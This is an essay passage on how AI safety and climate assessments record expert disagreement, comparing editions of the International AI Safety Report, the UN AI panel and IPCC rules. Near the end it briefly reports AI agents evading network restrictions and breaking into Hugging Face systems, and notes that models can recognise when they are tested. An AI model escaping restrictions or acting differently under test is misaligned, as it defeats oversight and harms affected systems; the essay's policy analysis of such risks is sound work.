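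Seoighe's notes were published with his name and reasons, so anyone can check whether later editions reflect them. His complaint about tone may have had some effect. The 2025 edition warns that uncertainty about AI "can evoke fatalism" and stresses that people's choices will determine its future, although the interim version had already made a similar point. His request about human rights had less effect, since the 2026 edition leaves them largely to other assessments. People outside the project can't trace a senior adviser's comments in this way.

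### Loss of control in three editions

Most of the disagreement in the report appears in the main text, as a description of what experts think. The UK government says the report highlights areas of "uncertainty, consensus or dissent". Journalists noticed these areas, and Computer Weekly headlined its story about the interim version *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*.

The dispute about whether people could lose control of AI systems runs through all three editions, and the wording changes each time:

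| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who doubt it | Consider it implausible | Consider it implausible | Consider it implausible |
| Experts who think it likely | Have a group of their own | Have a group of their own | Have no group of their own |
| Experts who worry mainly because it would be severe | Consider the likelihood "low" | Consider the likelihood "modest" | Consider it "sufficiently likely" to merit attention |
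| Size of each group | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Main source of the disagreement | No agreed method for assessing the likelihood | Mixed evidence that is hard to interpret | Different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will behave and where people will use it |
| Disagreement appears in the executive summary | Yes | Yes | No |

The wording changed from "low" to "modest" between the 2024 and 2025 editions. Perhaps the experts in that group had become more worried, or perhaps an editor just preferred "modest". A reader can't tell, because neither edition gives a probability or cites a survey at that point.

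The 2026 wording groups together people with very different views. Everyone on the invented ten-expert panel, from the members at 1% to those at 40%, could say that loss of control is likely enough to merit attention, given how severe it would be. The 2025 wording would have separated at least some of them.

A minister who reads only the 2026 executive summary won't learn that experts disagree about loss of control. The summary says, fairly, that current systems lack the abilities needed for it but are improving in relevant areas. It does report that economists disagree about job losses, though, so lack of space doesn't fully explain the omission.

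The 2026 account is better in other ways. Clare and colleagues give two reasons why some experts consider catastrophic outcomes implausible: AI systems may never develop the abilities they would need, or monitoring may catch dangerous behaviour in time. Those reasons are useful to a funder, since experiments can test whether monitoring works. The 2026 Singapore Consensus no longer mentions the sceptics.

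The editions rarely name sceptics. All three name Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, three pioneers of computing, as people who worried about losing control of machines. Experts who consider such a loss of control implausible appear as "some" or "others", with reference numbers. The 2025 edition also quotes "one founding figure in modern machine learning" who thinks people should not resist AI replacing them, but readers must look up the reference to learn who this is. This doesn't misstate anyone's view, but a hurried reader may think the famous people are all on one side.

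Small edits can also change what evidence appears to show. In 2024, the writers noted that the statement on extinction risk signed by several hundred AI researchers described that risk "without explicitly referring to loss of control". In 2025, they wrote that loss of control "was among the concerns" that led people to sign. Many signatories probably did have it in mind, but the statement hadn't changed, and it gives no reasons.

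Writers can indicate how common a view is among experts without a survey. The interim version calls the idea that automation will cause a dramatic fall in demand for workers "relatively fringe" among economists. This description is imprecise and may now be out of date, but it is much more informative than "some economists believe".

### Forecasts of AI progress

The editions also present the dispute about the pace of AI progress differently. In 2024, some experts thought a slowdown was "by far most likely", while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. They mainly disagreed about whether developers could keep improving AI by "scaling" (training models with ever more data and computing power) or would need new breakthroughs.

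The 2025 edition reports the same dispute and explains it in much the same way, but its headline finding is that progress could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid". Few if any experts would disagree with that, and almost no future event could prove it wrong.

Bengio was more specific in a signed note at the front. Writing had ended on 5 December 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced test results for o3, a new model. He wrote that the results were evidence that the pace of progress "may remain high or even accelerate". He admitted that, until recently, he and many other experts had thought one of them was out of reach. He warned that there was no public information about how o3 performed in the real world.

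A chair needs some power of this kind, because 96 experts can't renegotiate a text in a few weeks. The chair is also unusually honest in the note about a mistaken expectation. But no other contributor had a page to write in the first person, so a writer who thought test scores were a poor guide to real work had nowhere to print a reply.

In 2026, Bengio promised "more specific scenarios and forecasts", and some of them quantify the disagreement. In a pilot study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the eight-week debate about AI catastrophe, people estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024.

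| Group | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| Experts in AI forecasting | 20% |
| Superforecasters | 8% |
| Forecasters, if AI outperforms people on month-long research projects | 18% |

These three numbers are more useful than "experts disagree" because a reader can see who is on each side, roughly how far apart they are, and which development would make the forecasters more worried. But the medians hide any split within a group, and Clare and colleagues don't give the number of forecasters beside the medians.

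The 2026 edition also includes four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. In them, AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The OECD considers all four plausible and Clare and colleagues attach no probabilities to them, so the range is as wide as in 2025. But each scenario now describes what AI can do, which people can check against events. If progress continues, for instance, AI systems in 2030 can complete many professional tasks that would take a person a month.

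The writers sometimes give each side's reasons without numbers. One side expects organisations to adopt AI quickly and points to the rapid uptake of AI tools in some sectors, while the other argues that organisations and regulators take years to adapt. Clare and colleagues add that policies designed for fast adoption may come too early, and that those that assume slow adoption may not be enough. This might help a policymaker more than another median would, because it connects the disagreement to a decision.

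The points of agreement in a report can be as uninformative as the disagreements. The 2025 edition reports a "broad consensus among researchers" that it would help to know how fast AI will advance, how models work internally and how to make them behave reliably. Few people could object to any of these, and a funder can't tell from the list which to pay for first.

### Narrowing the report to "emerging risks"

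An editor can also remove a disagreement by narrowing the report's scope. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", which Clare and colleagues define as those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. A footnote lists issues that the 2025 edition covered and this one doesn't, including bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Market concentration and the gap in AI research between rich and poor countries also no longer have their own sections.

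Some of these topics had only recently gained more space. In a note to the interim version, Bengio wrote that he wanted the next report to discuss the global "AI Divide" and the environment in more detail. The 2025 report had sections on both, which the 2026 report dropped.

Bengio explains the change by saying that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report complements other work, such as that of the UN's new scientific panel on AI. He says the decision followed "extensive consultation" but doesn't say who took part or whether anyone objected.

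Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) proposed almost the same division of labour in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. They wanted the UN to produce a broad report with close involvement from governments, and a separate group of independent scientists to write a faster, annual report on the risks of advanced AI. They thought one organisation could not be fast, rigorous and inclusive at the same time.

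They also criticised the interim version for leaving out recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which already affect many people, and for covering risks but not benefits, a complaint they supported with Seoighe's note. They added that the few dozen countries involved were mostly wealthy, and that the writers had no way to use confidential company data or hear from the public. Pouget and colleagues also objected that Britain had set the procedures unilaterally, "granting full editorial control to the chair". The UK government (2025) describes the procedures as "agreed by the Chair and Expert Advisory Panel". Both accounts could be true if Britain wrote the rules and the panel accepted them afterwards.

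Two of the critics who wrote the paper also worked on the report. Kwan Yee Ng helped write all three editions, and Scott Singer joined the writing group for 2026.

Bengio had answered some of the criticisms in advance, in his note in the interim version. He blamed the short time available for many of the gaps, but defended the focus on general-purpose AI as "the right decision". He said he had kept companies out to avoid conflicts of interest, and he invited them and civil society groups to submit evidence for the next edition. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta then reviewed the 2025 edition, and OpenAI joined the reviewers in 2026. This opened the process to more outside comment, but the chair still decided what to do with it.

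The narrower scope matters most to experts who think governments should spend their money on present harms. In the 2025 edition, bias and loss of control were neighbouring sections in the same chapter, so readers could compare a well-documented problem with a disputed possibility and ask which deserved more money. The 2026 edition keeps loss of control but has no section on bias, so readers no longer see the two side by side. The choice of scope left out the case for bias research without anyone losing a vote or having a comment rejected.

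The change probably also increases the chair's influence. Clare and colleagues chose emerging risks because scientific understanding of them is "thinnest". When there are few good studies, a writer's misdescriptions are harder to correct, and more depends on the writer's judgement about which experts to mention and how seriously to take them.

Still, Clare and colleagues told readers in a footnote what they had removed and why, so people who care about privacy or copyright know to look elsewhere. The 2026 Singapore Consensus left out agent foundations without explanation.

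### What does an author's name mean on a research agenda?

Research agendas are closer to roadmaps, and many also have dozens of authors. One is *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which Lee Sharkey and nearly thirty others published in January 2025. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out in detail how an AI model computes its answers. According to a note in the paper, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, synthesised the authors' perspectives, and the result does not necessarily reflect the views of any individual author.

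Pouget and colleagues make a weaker disclaimer, saying only that authorship of their paper "does not imply agreement with every point". A reader can reasonably infer that each of the 24 agrees with most of it. The note in *Open Problems* doesn't support even that inference, since someone who wrote two pages of it about one technique may think half of the other problems aren't worth solving.

Another approach is to list endorsers separately from authors. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper on monitoring the written reasoning of AI models, has a long list of authors and a short list of "expert endorsers", including Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Endorsers have no other role in the paper, so their names can only mean support. But they endorse the paper as a whole, so Hinton's endorsement doesn't show how highly he would rank this research against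 anything else.

A contributor's name on a report can reveal little about that person's own priorities. Stephen Casper, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helped write all three editions of the International AI Safety Report, coordinated the writing of the first Singapore Consensus with four others, and co-wrote *Open Problems*. Someone could read all five documents without learning which research Casper would fund first.

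These disclaimers are reasonable, since few experts would join a project if they had to defend every line. But with a note like the one in *Open Problems*, a long author list is only weak evidence that any single problem in the paper is important.

### Language models as drafters

A chair with thousands of comments to read might ask a language model to summarise them or to suggest wording that everyone can accept. In October 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind described a system for the second task in the journal *Science*. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It helps small groups write a joint statement on a political question:

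1. Each member writes down an opinion.
2. A language model drafts several possible group statements.
3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predictions to choose one.
4. The members criticise that statement, and the system uses their criticisms to produce a revised version.

More than 5,700 people took part in the experiments. They tended to prefer the system's statements to human mediators' statements, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The researchers also compared the wording of the statements with what each member had written. The revised statements kept to the majority's position but gave the minority's criticisms more weight than its size alone would justify.

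This is better treatment than many dissenters get from a committee. But the system is meant to produce one statement that the group will accept, so the minority can influence the wording without a reader of the statement being able to tell that there was a minority. The participants were members of the public discussing political questions, and the experiments didn't test whether a statement about a technical matter would be accurate.

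Plain summaries seem to represent minority views less well. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 language models summarise Americans' opinions. For two of the questions, about tariffs and how AI changes people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions each and asked every participant whether their view differed from most people's. The models summarised all 1,000 opinions, and a separate model trained on human ratings scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

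| Group compared with everyone else | Tariffs | AI in people's lives |
|---|---|---|
| People who thought their view was unusual | Up to 0.08 lower | About 0.02 lower |
| People whose text was statistically unusual | 0.03 lower on average | 0.04 lower on average |

When the researchers chose people at random instead, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002. A gap of 0.08 is large for this study, where the average scores of the best and worst models on the main test were only about 0.07 apart.

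The two minorities in the table overlapped by less than 10%. One participant who felt unusual had written that more data was needed on tariffs, which is a common view. Another didn't feel unusual but had made the rare argument that tariffs help to restart conversations about race. The chair of an expert panel therefore can't find every minority view by asking who feels outnumbered, because an expert with an original argument may not realise that nobody else has made it.

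The scores are only a rough guide, because the scoring model's judgments correlated with people's at about 0.48, though this was much better than the general-purpose models did. The study also used models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) draws on this research to call for ways to represent diverse views "without collapsing them into false consensus". It also reports that the order in which a model receives opinions affects the summary. The 2025 study lists "order bias" among its findings in the introduction, but its analysis found no meaningful effect of order. People who summarise research can make mistakes too, so it would be unfair to compare a model with a perfect human chair.

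Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, propose giving a language model a larger role. In their version of the Delphi method, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reviews the published evidence and answers the questionnaire alongside a small panel of senior experts. A human facilitator chooses the model's sources, runs the process and sorts the experts' reasons into types. In the full trials, six experts answered 143 questions about endurance training, and another panel of six answered 159 about strength training. There was only one round, so no one had to answer again after seeing the group's average.

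The facilitator then puts each item into one of four categories:

- **Strong consensus.** At least 75% of the experts agree, for clearly shared reasons.
- **Conditional consensus.** The ratings vary, but the reasons show that the experts agree once they specify the conditions.
- **Operational consensus.** Between 67% and 74% lean the same way, and the others have only minor reservations.
- **Divergent.** The experts' ratings or reasons can't be reconciled.

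Sorting by reasons as well as scores is better than using a consensus threshold alone. Suppose one AI expert rates a safety test as useful and another rates it as useless, but both think it works only on models that can't tell they're being tested. "Conditional consensus" describes their position better than a split vote would. The "divergent" category also allows the results to show real disagreement.

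The facilitator decides whether an apparent disagreement is really conditional agreement. Speed and Metwally report consensus on more than 90% of items, but it is hard to know how much of that consensus came from the experts and how much from the facilitator's sorting. A simple check would be to show each expert the final category and ask whether it was fair.

Gemini also reproduced 95% of the conclusions in six published medical consensus documents. The researchers told it to use only evidence from before each document came out, but the conclusions may have been in its training data. Even if they weren't, reproducing a consensus is a different skill from noticing a good argument against one. Speed and Metwally found that the model lacked the practical experience that the human experts drew on, and objections often come from such experience.

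Using AI models to summarise comments would raise a further difficulty for an AI safety roadmap, because AI companies make the models. Bengio kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. A chair who asked Gemini to summarise comments on whether governments should slow AI development would be giving a Google product a part in the drafting. The chair could have models from several companies summarise the same comments and publish the comments alongside the summaries, so that anyone whose objection was left out could say so.

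## How do intergovernmental assessments handle dissent?

Yoshua Bengio makes the final decisions on the International AI Safety Report. Governments have a much larger role in some other scientific assessments (official reviews of existing research that experts write to inform governments). The best known come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose member governments negotiate the wording of each summary, sentence by sentence. The IPCC also has written rules for handling disagreements. The resolution that created the UN's scientific panel on AI, which first met in March 2026, contains no such rules.

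### How the IPCC produces a report

Two UN agencies set up the IPCC in 1988, and 195 governments now belong to it. It does no research of its own. Volunteer scientists assess what others have published, in four main steps:

1. **Choosing authors.** Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and a bureau of scientists picks the author teams. The 2021 report on the physical science of climate change had 234 authors.
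2. **First review.** Outside experts comment on a first draft.
3. **Second review.** Experts and governments comment on a second draft and on a draft summary for policymakers. The 2021 report drew about 78,000 comments in all.
4. **Approval.** Government delegates go through the summary line by line. Authors attend, to make sure that each sentence still matches the chapters behind it. The delegates accept the full report as a whole, without editing it line by line.

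The IPCC publishes the review comments with the authors' replies, so an outsider can look up how the authors answered an objection. The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus contain no such record.

The *Principles Governing IPCC Work* commit member governments to "use all best endeavours to reach consensus". If they can't agree on a report, "differing views shall be explained and, upon request, recorded". Differences about science go into the report, and those about policy or procedure go into the record of the meeting. An appendix on the procedures for preparing reports instructs lead authors to identify "disparate views for which there is significant scientific or technical support" and give the arguments for them. Review editors, who don't write the chapters, have to check that the text reflects genuine controversies.

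These rules protect minority views better than most of the AI documents do, but they have two gaps. The authors decide whether a view has "significant" support. The right to have a differing view recorded belongs to the IPCC's member governments, so a lead author who objected, as James Neel did in 1956, would have no equivalent right.

Delegates can also settle a dispute by deleting the disputed material. In April 2014, governments meeting in Berlin couldn't agree on charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, partly because the groupings might have affected climate negotiations. They cut the charts from the summary, though the data stayed in the full report, which few ministers read. Several of the report's authors criticised the deletion in the journal *Science* a few months later.

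### Words with fixed meanings

Since "likely" means different things to different people, the IPCC gives such words numerical meanings:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99% to 100% |
| Very likely | 90% to 100% |
| Likely | 66% to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | 0% to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 0% to 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0% to 1% |

A separate scale for confidence runs from "very low" to "very high". Authors choose a level by rating the evidence as limited, medium or robust and its agreement as low, medium or high.

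The International AI Safety Report changed "low" to "modest" between editions without making clear whether the probability had moved. A fixed scale would have prevented this, but it wouldn't show when experts are split. If the invented ten-expert panel applied the scale to its average of 20.5%, it would call an AI catastrophe "unlikely". The members at 1% would accept that word, but the scale's term for the 40% that other members gave is "about as likely as not".

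The confidence scale has a similar weakness. "Medium confidence" could describe plentiful evidence that points in different directions, or a few studies that all agree. A funder would probably want to resolve the conflict in the first case and pay for more studies in the second, but can't tell which case applies unless the authors also report their separate judgments of the evidence and the agreement.

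### The missing ice

In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected that sea levels would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s. The range excluded future rapid changes in the flow of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets. Satellites had shown some glaciers speeding up, but the models of the time couldn't reproduce this. The authors wrote that "understanding of these effects is too limited to assess their likelihood". They added that the upper figures would rise by 0.1 to 0.2 metres if the ice loss grew in step with warming, and that they couldn't rule out a larger increase.

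The summary included the caveat, but a range is easier to quote than a caveat. The top of this range was well below the 0.88 metres in the previous report, so someone comparing the two reports could conclude that the outlook had improved.

*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer et al., 2007) argued that the drive for consensus had led the IPCC to emphasise what its models could calculate and to neglect the outcomes that would matter most if they happened. It said that governments already accepted that the climate was changing, so they now needed a full account of the uncertainty more than another show of agreement. It recommended that IPCC authors give observations and evidence from past climates as much weight as models, use formal surveys of expert judgment, and explain why experts disagreed.

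Later reports handled the ice differently. These ranges cover all the main emissions scenarios in each report, and their starting dates differ slightly:

| Report | Projected rise by about 2100 | Rapid ice loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.09 to 0.88 m | Considered very unlikely this century |
| 2007 | 0.18 to 0.59 m | Future changes in ice flow left out of the range |
| 2013 | 0.28 to 0.98 m | Partly included, with a warning that an Antarctic collapse could add several tenths of a metre |
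| 2021 | 0.28 to 1.01 m | Partly included, with a separate projection approaching 2 m |

The authors labelled the separate 2021 projection for very high emissions "low confidence" and described it as a low-likelihood, high-impact possibility. The summary's chart shows it as a dashed line far above the main ranges, and the text gives a rise of up to 5 metres by 2150. The estimate drew partly on a survey of 22 ice-sheet experts, the kind of evidence that Oppenheimer and colleagues had asked for.

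An engineer designing a sea wall for a nuclear power station can plan for 2 metres, while someone building a beach café can use the main range. A single blended estimate would have suited neither. The dashed line doesn't show how many scientists expect such a rise, though, so it records a possibility the authors couldn't rule out rather than a minority view.

### Do these reports err on the side of caution?

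Keynyn Brysse and colleagues (2013) argue in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* that the ice case is part of a pattern. They think climate scientists tend to underestimate bad outcomes because the profession values restraint and because raising a false alarm harms a scientist more than being too calm. In one of their examples, sea level rose by about 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006, while the IPCC's central projection had been less than 2. Arctic sea ice also shrank faster than most models had predicted.

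There are counterexamples. The IPCC's 2007 volume on climate impacts claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim had no sound basis, and the IPCC withdrew it in 2010. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that assessments sometimes predict too much, though they think this happens less often than predicting too little. Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues (2025) checked the sea-level projection in the IPCC's second report, from the mid-1990s. Its middle estimate for the next thirty years was a rise of almost 8 centimetres, and the sea rose by about 9. The forecast was very good, but the report underestimated the contribution from ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, so other errors must have partly cancelled this one.

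The evidence for excessive caution is fairly strong for ice and weaker for climate science in general. Brysse and colleagues chose particular cases, whereas a fair test would compare every projection with what happened. Oppenheimer also co-wrote their paper, so it isn't independent confirmation of the 2007 criticism.

### An assessment that printed reservations

An assessment of farming helps illustrate the IPCC rule that lets governments have differing views recorded. The International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development brought together about 400 authors under the direction of Robert Watson, a former chair of the IPCC. When governments met in Johannesburg in April 2008 to approve the results, they disagreed about subjects including trade and genetically modified crops.

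Fifty-eight governments eventually approved the executive summary. Australia, Canada and the United States did not fully approve it, and their reasons appear in an annex. Australia welcomed the exercise but could not agree with all the assertions and options. Governments could also attach a reservation to a single passage. Britain noted that "food sovereignty" had no internationally agreed definition, and China and the United States objected that the section on biotechnology wasn't balanced.

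A reader can therefore see who objected, to which passage and, briefly, why. But the reservations came from governments, which have to consider their farmers and exporters, so they don't show how the 400 authors were divided. They also don't cover participants who left. Monsanto and Syngenta, which sell genetically modified seed, withdrew before the final meeting, and the annex has no statement from either.

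### A panel without rules for dissent

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. It has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Bengio, who is Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The panel must publish one summary report a year and can also issue shorter "thematic briefs". It may not prescribe policy or cover military uses of AI.

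The resolution contains detailed requirements on conflicts of interest, but nothing on how the members should make decisions, who should review their drafts or what happens if they disagree. Three months earlier, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed notes of dissenting opinions. It also proposed an advisory council that could vote by a two-thirds majority to amend a report's wording or, if consensus failed, to approve the final text.

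In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains why governments couldn't agree on a fuller set of principles for the panel. Those countries wanted some link between governments and the panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Governments therefore passed a vague resolution and left the panel's leaders to write the rules, whereas at the IPCC governments decide the rules together.

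Because governments don't control the panel, no delegation can delete a chart, and the panel can work much faster. An IPCC cycle takes six or seven years, according to Oweke, but in a United Nations transcript of the launch briefing, Ressa says the panel's members wrote their first report in about a month and a half. Bengio defended the arrangement to reporters, saying that truth gets distorted when it mixes with preferences, and gave the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summary as an example. Governments discuss policy separately, at an annual UN meeting on AI governance.

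The IPCC's rules restrain authors as well as governments. By contrast, if the AI panel's co-chairs and members settle a dispute among themselves, the resolution does not entitle the losing side to a footnote.

### What "broad consensus" covers

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, released on 1 July 2026, describes the panel's mandate as documenting "international scientific consensus and disagreements". The resolution doesn't mention either, so this rather encouraging reading of the mandate is the members' own.

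According to the disclaimer, the report represents "a broad consensus among its members", but "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The members describe their agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous". Ressa described the report differently at the United Nations briefing, calling it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and "the minimum we all agree on".

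They can't both be literally true. If all 40 members agreed on everything in the report, the disclaimer would be unnecessary. If they didn't, some of the contents go beyond the minimum they all accept, and readers can't tell which. The difference affects how readers should judge the report's tone. They should expect the excessive caution that Brysse and colleagues describe if every finding had to satisfy the most doubtful member, but a confident majority could have overruled the doubters if a finding needed only broad support.

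The body of the report shows some disagreements well and others hardly at all. The economic forecasts are among the better examples. The panel gives several, with references:

- AI adds less than 1% to productivity over ten years.
- The economy is 5% to 7% larger after ten years than it would have been.
- Output rises about tenfold, while wages fall sharply and workers' share of income drops from about 60% towards zero. This comes from a scenario in which AI can do nearly all work.

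A policymaker can see at once that the experts disagree widely. A footnote explains why, citing a large survey of economists and other forecasters. Most of the disagreement remained even when the forecasters assumed the same pace of AI progress, because they differed mainly about how labour markets would absorb AI.

Bengio told reporters almost the opposite of what the footnote says. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that economists typically reach different conclusions because they picture AI's future abilities differently. His answer was unscripted, and it may be true of other economists. But the two explanations call for different research. If the footnote is right, better forecasts of AI progress won't do much to settle the economic dispute, and governments should study how firms and workers respond.

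The survey's headline figure is also hard to interpret. In the main text, the panel describes 1.2% a year as AI's contribution to US productivity by 2030. In the footnote, 1.2% is total productivity growth, which would include gains unrelated to AI. The figure is also further from the first forecast in the list than it looks. That forecast, "under 1%", is a total for ten years, while 1.2% a year would come to nearly 13% over the same period.

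The panel treats deepfakes in elections less consistently. In a box on the subject, it writes that some experts associate recent cases with interference using AI and that "others contest that characterization", but it doesn't identify the experts or give their reasons. In an earlier section, it states as fact that there are "documented cases of elections being heavily influenced" by deepfakes of candidates, without mentioning the dispute.

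The treatment of jobs has a similar problem. One study found that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel calls the contrast "evidence that the same technology can produce different outcomes in different institutional environments". That may be right, but the results might also differ because the studies covered different workers or used different methods. The panel is more careful near the end, writing that current research allows no clear conclusion about the effects on jobs.

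That caution comes from a list of seven areas in which the panel can't yet draw confident conclusions, including economic growth, terrorists' use of AI to make biological weapons, and whether governance measures work. Such a list is very useful for planning research. Loss of control over AI systems isn't on it, although the panel presents the seven only as examples. In its passages on loss of control, the panel writes that the risk "grows significantly" as systems gain autonomy and that current oversight can't manage it adequately, but it doesn't mention experts who consider the danger remote.

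The panel's outline of possible futures also leaves out the view that AI progress will stall. It notes shortages of energy and data, but runs from today's AI agents to self-improving systems and "exponential acceleration" in the long term. Bengio was more even-handed at the United Nations briefing, where he told journalists that some researchers believe progress has reached a plateau. He saw no evidence for this, but accepted that companies could "hit a wall" as soon as the next month.

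### Critics and later briefs

In *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), Fudan University praised the experts for reaching "a high degree of scientific consensus" in a very short time.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, saw the same unity as a fault. They argue that 40 experts from different disciplines and regions were bound to disagree, and that the panel had played down their disagreements. They asked it to publish its threshold for consensus, its treatment of minority positions and its responses to outside comments. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the paper was not opposing the panel's existence.

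They also object that catastrophic risks and the most advanced systems get more attention than the harms AI already causes. Ressa said the negotiations had pulled the members towards the centre, away from the most alarming claims. These accounts could both be true, because negotiating over sentences does little to correct the choice of topics. The panel could have worded every claim about catastrophe cautiously and still given the subject too much space.

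Definitions raise the same difficulty. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, complains that the panel's 40 experts agreed to define AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act", a definition that leaves out the people who develop and train them. Salvaggio thinks this undermines the report's own finding that design and deployment decisions are the main cause of harm.

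The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI followed with its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September. The brief examines an incident from that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got around network restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), adds that the members didn't treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable.

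The brief is more open than the July report about the dispute over catastrophe. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) quotes the panel's acknowledgement that some experts find human extinction or marginalisation plausible and others "dismiss these scenarios as highly unlikely". The brief still gives no numbers for either group.

This didn't satisfy the critics, because they see the incident as an ordinary failure of security and oversight by a company. They think the law should hold the company liable, whatever the chance of extinction. The panel does discuss liability, but mainly as one difficult option among several. Recording both sides of the extinction debate leaves out people who think it is the wrong debate. To represent them, the panel would have to report objections to its choice of subject as well as to its findings.

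The panel has since broadened its subjects. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* describes a November brief on what countries need to benefit from AI, which found that they can benefit without building the most advanced models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans its first comprehensive report for 2027, so it still has time to adopt and publish a rule on dissent.

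### Three documents with overlapping authors

A minister who finds the same warning in the International AI Safety Report, the Singapore Consensus and the UN panel's report might think that three groups of experts had reached it separately. They overlap too much for that:

| 2026 document | Bengio's role | Links to the other documents |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report (February) | Chair | Came out first |
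| Singapore Consensus (second edition) | One of 14 members of the steering committee | Builds on the International AI Safety Report and follows its general structure |
| UN panel's preliminary report (July) | Co-chair | Cites the International AI Safety Report in at least seven places |

Others besides Bengio have worked on more than one of these efforts. Stephen Clare was a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report and contributed to the second Singapore Consensus. Stephen Casper and Kwan Yee Ng helped write both. Leslie Teo, an economist from Singapore, contributed to the Singapore Consensus and sits on the UN panel.

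Ideas travel between the documents too. One of the UN panel's main themes is the "evidence dilemma", meaning that governments may have to act before the evidence is clear because waiting could make it too late. The panel cites the International AI Safety Report for this. (The reference list includes that report twice, under separate numbers, so even a careful reader could count it as two sources.)

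The three documents also rely on the same kind of research. All of them warn that AI models can sometimes recognise when they are being tested. The Singapore Consensus cites the International AI Safety Report for this, and the UN panel cites a 2025 paper by Joe Needham and colleagues. Experiments support the claim well, but the two official reports that repeat it add no new experiments.

If a group of experts is six times more likely to endorse a claim when it is true than when it is false, Bayes' rule implies that one group's endorsement raises the claim's chance of being true from 5% to 24%. Three independent endorsements would raise it to about 92%, because each multiplies the odds by six. If the second and third groups merely copied the first, the chance should stay at 24%, and a reader who treated the three endorsements as independent could be far too confident.

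Most of the UN panel's members had no part in the other two documents, and they include specialists in human rights, health and languages who could have objected to a weak claim. Their agreement is therefore some evidence, though it would be stronger if readers knew which claims each member had examined and accepted.

These documents describe the experts' disagreement differently. The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's September brief mention experts who are sceptical about catastrophe, but the second Singapore Consensus and the panel's July report leave them out when discussing loss of control. Although Bengio helped to lead all of this work within a single year, a minister's impression of how divided the experts are could depend on which document the minister reads.

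## When does printing dissent inform readers, and when does it mislead them?

If dissenters write their own pages, readers don't have to rely on a chair's description of the disagreement. James Neel had no such page in a 1956 report on radiation, but the US National Academy of Sciences gave two dissenters space in a 1980 report on the subject.

### Two dissents from opposite sides

In 1976 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked the Academy to update its estimates of the cancers that low doses of radiation cause. The resulting report is usually called BEIR III, because it was the third in a series on the biological effects of ionizing radiation. The committee had fairly good data on high doses, notably from survivors of the atomic bombs, but little on low ones, so it had to assume a curve connecting the two. Members argued about three, where D is the dose and a and b are constants:

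- **Linear:** extra risk = aD
- **Quadratic:** extra risk = bD²
- **Linear-quadratic:** extra risk = aD + bD²

Suppose the linear, quadratic and linear-quadratic curves all predict 100 extra cancers in some population at 100 rads (a rad was the usual unit of absorbed dose). At 10 rads, the linear curve predicts 10 and the quadratic curve predicts 1. The linear-quadratic curve predicts about 6 if its two terms are equal at 116 rads, as the committee assumed at one point. Fabrikant (1981), in *Controversial Issues Confronting the BEIR III Committee*, acknowledged that low-dose estimates seemed to depend more on the assumed curve than on the human data.

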